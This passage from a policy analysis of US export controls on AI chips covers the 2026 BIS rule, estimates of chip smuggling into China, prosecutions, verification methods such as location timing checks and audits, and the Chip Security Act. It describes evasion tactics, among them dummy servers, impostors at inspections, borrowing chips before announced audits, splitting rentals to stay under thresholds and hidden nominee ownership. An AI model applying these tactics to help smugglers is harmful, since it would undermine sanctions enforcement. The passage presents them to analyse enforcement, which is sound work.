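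The second part of the rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. But buyers with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. The data-centre control still applies to them, so an American cloud company in Malaysia needs a licence for chips that will serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

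The Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also warns that it will watch for any country that tolerates evasion. It lists the possible consequences as import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower standing in the export control system, and penalties for the foreign companies and people involved.

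### Estimates of what gets through

The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and newer chips use about 2, so 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to roughly 750,000 to 1.1 million chips.

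The public evidence of diversion starts with a mismatch in trade statistics. The servers China reports importing from Taiwan are worth 75 times as much as those Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan counts an export to Malaysia and China counts an import from Taiwan.

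The mismatch shows that many servers reach China through third countries, but ordinary servers can lawfully take the same route, so Nanos and colleagues look at prices. In the Malaysian and Indonesian figures, the average unit is worth $350,000 to $450,000, about the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is higher than the average for servers going to the United States. This suggests that AI servers make up a larger share of the trade through Malaysia, though not necessarily that there are more of them.

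The price evidence is fairly strong, since few other servers cost so much. Lawful sales explain some of China's imports from Taiwan, because BIS has been licensing H200s for China since January 2026. But licensed H200s have to pass through the United States for testing, so lawful sales can't easily account for expensive servers arriving from Malaysia or Indonesia.

The total of 1.5 gigawatts is harder to check. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in the public statistics for 2026. At $400,000 for a server of eight chips, that is about 220,000 chips, which would use 0.3 to 0.45 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from other years and routes. The estimate also rests partly on data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The firm compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find in data centres outside China, so any data centre it has missed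 would make the gap look bigger.

Earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of chips had reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. The table converts the dollar figures at $50,000 a chip.

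| Estimate | Period | AI chips reaching China | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 (median) | Press reports and other open evidence |
| Financial Times | Three months of 2025 | At least 20,000 | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews |
| Nanos and colleagues, public figures | 2026 | At least 220,000 | Trade values and average prices |
| Nanos and colleagues, total | Up to December 2026 | 750,000 to 1.1 million | Private supply-chain data as well |

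These figures cover different periods and partly different routes, so they do not show how fast the traffic has grown. But they all indicate much more traffic than a few dealers carrying chips in suitcases could manage.

Sales records can also make smuggling look more common than it is. Nvidia billed customers in Singapore for 18 per cent of its revenue in the year to January 2025 but shipped less than 2 per cent there. International companies often use a Singapore office to handle invoices for goods that go elsewhere. Some commentators took the billing figure as a sign of smuggling.

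### What prosecutors have shown

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, and pointed out that its newest systems weigh nearly two tons. That October a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which is about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

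In November 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Their completed shipments totaled 400 A100s. The Department of Justice (2026) counts seventeen defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration and values the alleged smuggling at billions of dollars.

Most of that value seems to come from one indictment. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three men conspired to sell billions of dollars' worth of servers to buyers in China, using false documents, a pass-through company and dummy servers to fool inspectors. Two were arrested in March 2026 and the third is a fugitive. The allegations still have to be proved.

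The size of that case is also unclear. One FBI official spoke of billions of dollars' worth of servers, and another of "hundreds of servers". Even 900 servers at $400,000 each would cost only $360 million. The first official may have been counting everything the men planned to sell, while the second was counting only what they diverted. Alternatively, some of the servers may have been much larger machines.

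Guilty pleas and completed shipments account for a few thousand chips, while outside estimates run to hundreds of thousands. Prosecutors catch only some smugglers and have to prove each shipment, so their count is a minimum and doesn't settle whether the true figure is closer to 100,000 or a million.

### The Megaspeed inquiry

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. The Justice and Commerce Departments say Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers jointly inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the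 lead in a criminal investigation.

The two departments announced no charges when they described the case on 17 November 2026. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, reported that Megaspeed denied breaking any law and that BIS had still not put it on the Entity List. Alice Huang left Megaspeed in August 2025.

Renting chips to Chinese customers was generally lawful in those years, so investigators need to know where the chips are as well as who used them. If the chips stayed in Southeast Asian data centres, Megaspeed may have been serving China without diverting any. However, Morrison Foerster warns that BIS makes contestable claims in the new rule about whether some earlier such arrangements were legal.

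The new rule came out days after Jensen Huang stepped down from Nvidia following reports about his personal life, including his ties to Alice Huang. He was back by early December. The scandal more likely affected when the rule appeared than what it contained, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could hardly have written 132 pages in a week, and Wiley describes the rule as long-awaited. BIS also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text, which is unusual for a Commerce Department rule.

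### Will the trade move?

If smugglers can no longer use five countries, they may turn to a sixth. How much this weakens the rule depends on three quantities. Let *s* be the share of diverted chips that used to pass through the five countries, *b* the fraction of that traffic that the new licences block, and *m* the fraction of the blocked traffic that finds another route. Then

overall fall in diversion = *s* × *b* × (1 − *m*).

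Suppose half of all diverted chips went through the five, the licences block 80 per cent of those, and half of the blocked trade moves elsewhere. Diversion would then fall by 20 per cent, and by only 40 per cent even if none of the blocked trade moved.

Some evidence suggests that *m* is well above zero. In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement to two groups of countries that include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the countries that appear in the later cases, stayed outside the requirement. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips that July, yet the high prices in Malaysian and Indonesian trade date from 2026.

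This fits a trade that shifts from ring to ring, but Malaysia and Singapore were already big electronics hubs before 2023 and might have attracted smugglers anyway. Their fast-growing data-centre industry also gives traders there an innocent reason to order chips. A better test would be whether expensive servers start reaching China from new places in 2027.

BIS has prepared for that by letting the Commerce Secretary add countries to the list. Adding a country should be quicker than writing a new rule, though someone still has to notice the traffic first. The data-centre control is much harder to avoid by moving between countries, because it applies wherever the data centre is. A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia gains nothing by renting from a supplier in Mexico if both suppliers obey the rule. This half of the rule is therefore closer to the Diffusion Rule than to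 a belt of countries, except that it limits the customer rather than the country.

The United States itself may be the bigger gap. Nanos and colleagues believe that it is the largest source of chips re-exported to China. If so, *s* is smaller than in the example. If *s* were 30 per cent and the other numbers stayed the same, diversion would fall by only 12 per cent. They also point out that a Chinese company can lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. The chips never leave the country, so export controls do not apply. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate this remote access.

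### What the host countries lose

Truman offered Greece and Turkey $400 million to help them resist Soviet pressure, whereas Malaysia and Singapore face a licence requirement and the threat of more penalties. They also have less to fear from diverted chips and rented computing than Greece had from its guerrillas, since data centres that serve Chinese customers bring in rent and construction work.

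The rule began to disrupt business within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects. Some of the disruption may end once companies understand the rule and BIS starts granting licences.

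The exemption for US-headquartered buyers could have a more lasting effect. A Malaysian data-centre company has to wait for a licence to buy the same chips that an American competitor in the same country can import after filing a report. The security reason for the difference is that American courts can reach a parent company in Seattle much more easily than one in Johor. But the exemption also steers the region's AI business towards American cloud companies and gives local firms reason to see the rule as protection for their rivals. American control doesn't always prevent diversion either, as the Texas case showed.

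Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises BIS for naming the five without publishing its evidence on each country. Without that evidence, outsiders can't easily judge the choice, and the governments concerned don't know what they would have to change to get off the list. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain than that of the four Southeast Asian countries, because none of the cases above ran through it.

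Two of the five had already been acting on their own. Besides bringing fraud charges and taking part in the joint inspection, Singapore opened a separate inquiry into Megaspeed in February 2025. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) describes that inquiry as concerned with possible false declarations on server purchases. Singapore asked Washington for help that September and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to the Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Singapore was complaining that Washington gave it too little help with an investigation into American goods, whereas Lippmann expected client states to drag the United States into their quarrels.

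Host governments also have to consider China, the largest trading partner of each of the five. In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the United States that included promises to cooperate on export controls. Within weeks China's commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns" about it. Malaysia can therefore expect trouble from Washington if it tolerates evasion and from Beijing if it enforces American rules vigorously.

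Beijing has also given Chinese companies a reason to keep using foreign data centres. Keeping most of the licensed H200s outside the mainland lets it favour domestic chips at home while its companies train on Nvidia's abroad. The November rule makes this harder because the foreign data centres now need licences too.

### The case for the rule

The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) gives the plainest defence of the rule. In it, the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, said the rule closes a loophole that China had used for years, and that America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". The claim about sales is too strong, given that BIS had been licensing H200s for China since January, but he was right about the loophole. A company that could not buy 2,000 H100s in Malaysia could rent them there, and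 for training a model the difference hardly matters.

The data-centre control is also better targeted than a ban on renting. A Chinese university or start-up that needs a few hundred chips can still rent them, and so can a shopping site of any size that uses them for recommendations. Because the limit applies only to customers headquartered in China, a data centre in Norway can serve everyone else without a licence under this control. The Diffusion Rule would have capped chip exports to about 120 countries to achieve something similar.

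BIS can also reach much of the computing power that Chinese companies rented before the rule existed, because customers who rent keep no chips.

The licence requirement for the five countries is harder to defend on the public evidence. It covers every buyer there without a US parent, including hospitals and local banks, to catch smugglers who were already breaking the law. Its supporters can reply that existing law was not enough. Investigators had been looking into Megaspeed since 2024, and with a licence requirement they would have had to examine its customers before the chips shipped. But the requirement works only if BIS has the staff to check the applications and its licensing officers are better at spotting false names than Nvidia was.

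## Checking where chips are and what they are used for

In June 1946, four months after the Long Telegram, the United States offered the Soviet Union a nuclear arms control plan that depended on inspection. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage the mines and plants that could supply material for a bomb, and its inspectors could search for secret ones. No great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

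Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, banning the bombs first and discussing control afterwards. Moscow also refused to give up its veto and treated foreign inspectors as interference in its affairs. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. Inspection was only part of the reason Moscow withheld it, since Stalin was already building a bomb and probably would not have stopped on any terms.

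Containment did not require inspections in the Soviet Union, and the chip controls rely little on inspections in China. They depend instead on checks in the countries that chips pass through. These checks are easier than the ones Baruch proposed, because his inspectors would have had to show that no hidden plant existed anywhere in the Soviet Union, while an inspector in Malaysia only has to find that a chip is missing from where its owner said it would be. The checks can reveal hidden shipments, but they can't show what China would have done without the controls, and they miss any chips that China makes itself.

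### Visits to data centres

In an end-use check, a BIS officer visits a foreign buyer before or after a shipment to see whether the company exists and has the goods. BIS made around 1,500 of these checks in 2023 across all controlled products, when a single export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS's budget was about $191 million in 2024, and the Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even this would fully close the gap, which they also blame on the bureau's outdated technology.

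An inspector at a data centre compares the serial numbers on a sample of chips with a list of what should be there. BIS often lacks that list. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips an owner has received over the years, but not how many should be in the building today. Only data centres with special advance approval from BIS have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

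Inspectors can also be fooled. The dummy servers in the smuggling case of March 2026 allegedly carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors ask in advance for the names of everyone they will meet and check that the machines run. Stickers are easy to copy, but a working chip can prove its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware.

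Video inspections cost less than visits in person but are less reliable. Staff walk through the building with a camera while an auditor tells them which rack to open or what code to hold up. Because staff can't predict these instructions, they would have a harder time substituting a recording or an AI-generated feed.

### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't need to look at every chip. If a share *q* of the chips on a list is missing, and the inspector checks *n* of them at random, then

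chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of chips are missing, 50 random checks have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one missing chip. That chance is almost the same for a fleet of 100,000 chips as for one of 5,000, but small thefts are much harder to find.

| Share of chips missing | Found with 50 checks | Found with 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
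| 5% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |

These figures hold only if the inspector recognises a missing chip. If nine out of ten dummy chips pass as real, the chance of catching a 5 per cent theft with 50 checks drops from 92 per cent to 22 per cent. The sample must also be drawn from all the chips on the list, but inspectors visit one building at a time. Suppose one data centre in twenty is a front that has sent all its chips to China. An inspector who visits one site at random has a 1 in 20 chance of picking a front, however many chips he checks there.

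Out-of-date records cause false alarms. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year because of faults. At that rate, 50 random checks against a year-old list have a 20 per cent chance of including a chip that an honest owner has replaced.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest random return requests to sample individual chips instead of buildings. BIS would keep a central register of chips and owners, pick serial numbers at random, and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only about four hours, meeting the deadline would be weak evidence of where the chip had been. They therefore want owners to use a carrier such as FedEx or DHL, which makes it harder to send the chip from somewhere else.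 Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can spot a fake, so they would start with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

The calculations support this method if the register is complete. But BIS does not yet have a register that covers resales, and building one would require help from foreign governments and resellers.

### Timing a signal

A cheaper check uses the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long that took. Light in ordinary optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them travelling each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. In general,

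maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds.

The chip is usually much closer than this, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay.

Singapore is about 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 19 milliseconds must therefore be outside mainland China and Hainan. Signals travel faster by microwave or through hollow fibre than through ordinary fibre, at up to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would lower the limit to about 12 milliseconds. A chip in Johor, just across the strait from Singapore, should respond within a few milliseconds and pass.

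The check is harder near the border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond within 1.4 milliseconds, or 0.9 by the cautious standard, and the server would have to be very close to it. For cases like this, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding information from internet providers about how their networks are laid out.

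A fast answer shows that a chip is close, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, since an answer that takes 40 milliseconds to reach Singapore could come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. Avellar and Grunewald warn that cheats could hide a chip's position by sending its signals over an indirect route, or make it seem closer by using a fast private line. The private line would fool only an inspector who judges distance by typical network speeds, since no signal can travel faster than light. Taking over the server or copying the key out of the chip would be more serious. With the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen.

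Chips in a warehouse or in transit cannot respond to a check, and a smuggler can keep a chip off the internet. A missing response is therefore a useful warning only if owners have to connect their chips regularly and someone follows up when a chip does not respond.

The method is cheap enough to use widely. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is about the price of 30 AI servers. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100.

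### Nvidia's own tracking software

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software that can indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relays Reuters. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to monitor heat, errors and how hard the chips are working, and stressed that installing it was optional.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas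 Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is enough chips for a serious test of the technology, but a small part of what Nvidia sells in a year.

Three days later Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that he said the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to the companies that build them into servers. The new requirement can miss this kind of diversion too, because a front company that buys servers from a reseller and claims to be a hospital is not a neocloud, so Nvidia may never ask it to install the tool. Huang also acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the tool.

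### Who is using the chips

A customer in Beijing can rent a chip that never leaves Johor, so location checks can't detect prohibited rentals. The November 2026 rule therefore requires data centres and exporters to look into who owns and controls their customers.

Checking who a customer is before selling to them is what banks call "know your customer". A cloud company collects the customer's registration documents, the names of its directors and main shareholders, and a description of its planned work. It then compares the names with the government's lists of restricted companies and people. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald also want exporters to trace the chain of owners, using commercial services that search company filings.

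Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60 per cent of a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns 60 per cent of a cloud business in Singapore. The Beijing company controls the Singapore business but is entitled to only 36 per cent of its profits. A check would detect this control if it followed ownership up the chain one company at a time, but not if it multiplied the percentages and looked for a majority. Neither method would work if a Singaporean lawyer held the shares in her own name under a private agreement with the Beijing company, because no public filing would show the real owner.

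Only a few large distributors handle Nvidia's chips, but they sell through many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for what a reseller does only if they know, under BIS's broad definition of knowledge, that the reseller plans to divert the chips.

When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, Huang replied that the final users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was "a real problem". Mollman and Feldman also report that Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed well over a year after it stopped selling to Megaspeed, and that it had learned about some of them from recent press reports. If one of the world's richest companies needed journalists to find some of a former customer's affiliates, a small data-centre operator in Johor will struggle to trace such links.

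A customer can also divide its business among several suppliers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected data centres, and none of them would need a licence under the November rule's threshold. Dividing the chips this way makes it much harder to train one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it is less of a problem for running finished models, because each site can serve its own users. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warnings about suspicious customers, as American banks are allowed to do to detect money laundering.

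The cloud company that does the checking also earns rent from the customers it checks, so it has little reason to look hard. Independent auditors could review its work, but BIS has no system for approving them. A bill that the Senate passed unanimously in May 2026 would instead pay people who report violations to BIS and protect them from retaliation, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. This may do more against well-hidden fronts than another paperwork requirement, because an employee can reveal a secret ownership agreement that no search of company filings would find.

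### What the chips are computing

Even a correctly identified customer may use chips for undeclared purposes. The planners behind Baruch's proposal faced the same problem with atomic energy. In March 1946 a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal concluded that its peaceful and military uses were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". They thought inspectors could not reliably judge what a country intended to do with an enrichment plant. They therefore proposed that only an international authority run such plants, so that any national one would be a violation whatever its purpose.

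Civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart for AI than for uranium. A bomb needs uranium enriched to a much higher level than an ordinary power station does, but the same model for finding ships in satellite photographs can serve both a fisheries agency and a navy. The chip does the same multiplications with the same weights for both, and the only difference is who reads the results.

An outsider can still infer something about what chips are used for from their activity. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks while they exchange large amounts of data. Chips that run a finished model for the public are busier when more people are awake. In 2022 researchers using MIT's Supercloud system released labelled records of about 3,000 AI jobs, including readings such as power use and memory activity. Simple classifiers could usually recognise the type of neural network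 from those readings. But the classifiers were trained on data from users who were not hiding anything, and an inspector who knows that a network processes images still can't tell whether it is used to examine lungs or to identify tanks.

The amount of computing is easier to measure. Avellar and Grunewald would have cloud companies calculate it for each large customer as

total operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips.

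For 700 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak for 90 days, this comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or 6 per cent of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A cloud company can check the figure against its bills and electricity use. The total would show whether a customer could have trained a frontier model, but it would not reveal smaller military projects. Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

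Chips could also record what they do. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that they occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. An inspector would collect the snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that reproduce them. This could expose a training run that a developer had hidden or misdescribed. The scheme would require new chip software and a developer willing to open its records, and it could not show who would use the model after training.

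Privacy technology makes direct inspection harder. Recent Nvidia chips offer confidential computing, which keeps a customer's data and model encrypted outside the chip so that even the data centre's owner cannot read them. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this. The same features let a chip prove its identity for a location check, so an inspector can reliably confirm where a chip is without being able to see what it is used for.

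The methods left to export officials resemble Acheson and Lilienthal's. Limits on TPP and on rented computing restrict what a customer can do, whatever its plans. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems is different, because a data centre operator that relies on it has to know what its customer is computing. One way to check a customer's claims about its computing is to compare them with its known business. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this method as low, because a front company can choose a business that explains its orders.

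### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate text, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would require location verification in advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would also require a study of further measures, including protection against tampering and ways to verify what chips are computing. Chipmakers would also have to report possible diversion, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

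The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed a looser version in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism". Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic on-site audits count as one of them, so the department could comply without requiring any location signals. Rehman also objects that "periodic" does not mean random. An owner who knows the date of an audit can borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones, which invalidates the sampling arithmetic.

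The bill's chances improved sharply on 3 December 2026, when Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Even so, an advocate of tighter AI rules quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at no more than 65 per cent.

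Chipmakers have fought the bill, and in March 2026 their trade association called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its decision to require foreign cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence supports his account.

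The industry also wanted proof that the technology works at global scale before Congress required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a Catch-22, because companies can refuse to deploy the technology and then cite the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. Fleet Intelligence has weakened the industry's objection here too, although its users so far have had little reason to cheat.

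The security objection is more serious. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location checks would give attackers a new way into systems that use the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already send out data on their temperature and power use, so adding a location check would change little. That answer is reasonable if the check is only a signed reply to a timed message, which gives nobody control over the chip, but it is a poor defence of stronger measures. Foster originally wanted unlicensed chips to be prevented from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Anyone who broke into that system might be able to shut down data centres around the world.

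The privacy risk also depends on the design. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that location signals need not lead to government surveillance, and a timed reply reveals little beyond the rough position of a large building. Fleet Intelligence can collect much more, including how heavily each chip is working, from which Nvidia might infer when a customer is training a new model. A central register of chip owners would also be valuable to thieves and competitors. Congress could limit both risks by restricting what the checks collect and who may see it.

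The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that verification would let the United States export more. If chips had to report their location, for example, BIS could approve a Malaysian hospital's order quickly instead of treating the hospital as a possible smuggler. This is the best argument for the bill from the buffer countries' point of view, although the House committee's definition of a security mechanism does not entitle them to easier licences.

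### China's objection about back doors

China's government has a different fear, that a chip able to report its location might also give Americans access to it. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to read data or take control. Nvidia denied having any, and when it announced the tracking software, it said that its processors have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

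Beijing has an obvious reason to discourage location checks, which would make smuggling harder. But American lawmakers have given it some grounds for suspicion, since a chip that will not start without a licence has something very close to a kill switch. Malaysia or Brazil could reasonably worry about the same thing.

Nvidia's answer is to open-source the part of the tracking software that customers install, so they can read the code and see what it sends. The firmware inside the chip is still closed, so foreign governments have to trust what Nvidia says it does.

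## Open weights, distillation and know-how: spread without chips

A Chinese developer that cannot buy, rent or smuggle enough American chips can still get much of what other companies have made with theirs. It can download a published model, steal an unpublished one, train its own model on another model's answers, or read how others built theirs. None of these methods gives customs officers anything to inspect. The developer still needs its own chips afterwards, anywhere from two servers' worth to a full training cluster.

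### Published weights

An open-weight model is a file that anyone may download. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest at about a terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download on a one-gigabit home connection. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

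Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without having to train it. By Barnett's figures, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each can hold a terabyte of weights with some room left over.

Two servers are enough for a laboratory or a small army unit. A whole country needs far more, and the number depends on what people do with the model. Suppose each chip generates 1,850 tokens a second, roughly what DeepSeek reported for its H800s in 2025. A million people who each get 10,000 tokens of answers a day would keep about 63 chips busy. If each of them had software agents generating 10 million tokens a day, that would take about 63,000 chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how much China uses an open model but can't stop China from having it.

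The United States has never required a licence to publish weights. In 2024, the *Open Model Weights Report* from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, advised the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. In a 2026 letter described in ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed, added their names within a day.

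By 2026 the leading open-weight models were Chinese, so open weights spread mostly from the country that Washington is trying to contain. In July, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace offering developers hundreds of AI systems. OpenRouter is a small and price-conscious part of the market, since big customers of OpenAI or Anthropic usually buy from them directly. Still, some American developers choose Chinese models, mostly because they cost less.

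This outward spread is closer than anything in the chip trade to what worried Kennan, because it gives Chinese companies users and influence abroad. But an American start-up that downloads a Chinese model does so by choice, whereas Greece was fighting guerrillas. Export controls are also not designed to keep foreign products out. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese model company on the Entity List for distillation and was relying on narrower measures such as procurement bans.

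In August 2026 the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing the most capable models before release. It covers only closed American models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports. Leaving out open models is strange, because publishing the weights is the one kind of release that a developer can't undo. The exclusion may be temporary, since officials could still review an open model that made a breakthrough.

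### The 2025 control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first American export control on model weights. It applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. 16,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would take about six months to perform that many operations, which is more than two and a half times what Meta used for Llama 3.1. National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence for every destination. BIS would normally have approved exports to first-tier allies and refused the rest.

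The control also applied to models trained abroad, because BIS treated a foreign data centre full of controlled chips as a kind of factory and the weights as its product. A German company that trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Germany would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil.

Published weights were exempt because American export law does not cover freely available information. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added that none of its conditions for approved data centres should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". A company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one Brazilian customer could therefore lawfully have put them online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download them.

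The threshold also rose with the best open model. If someone published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, BIS would no longer control closed models trained with less, since restricting them would achieve little once a larger model was freely available. But the exemption did not depend on who published the model, so a Chinese company could in principle have freed American models from control by releasing a larger one of its own. The number of operations is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth of the threshold, and performed about as well as the leading American models of mid-2024.

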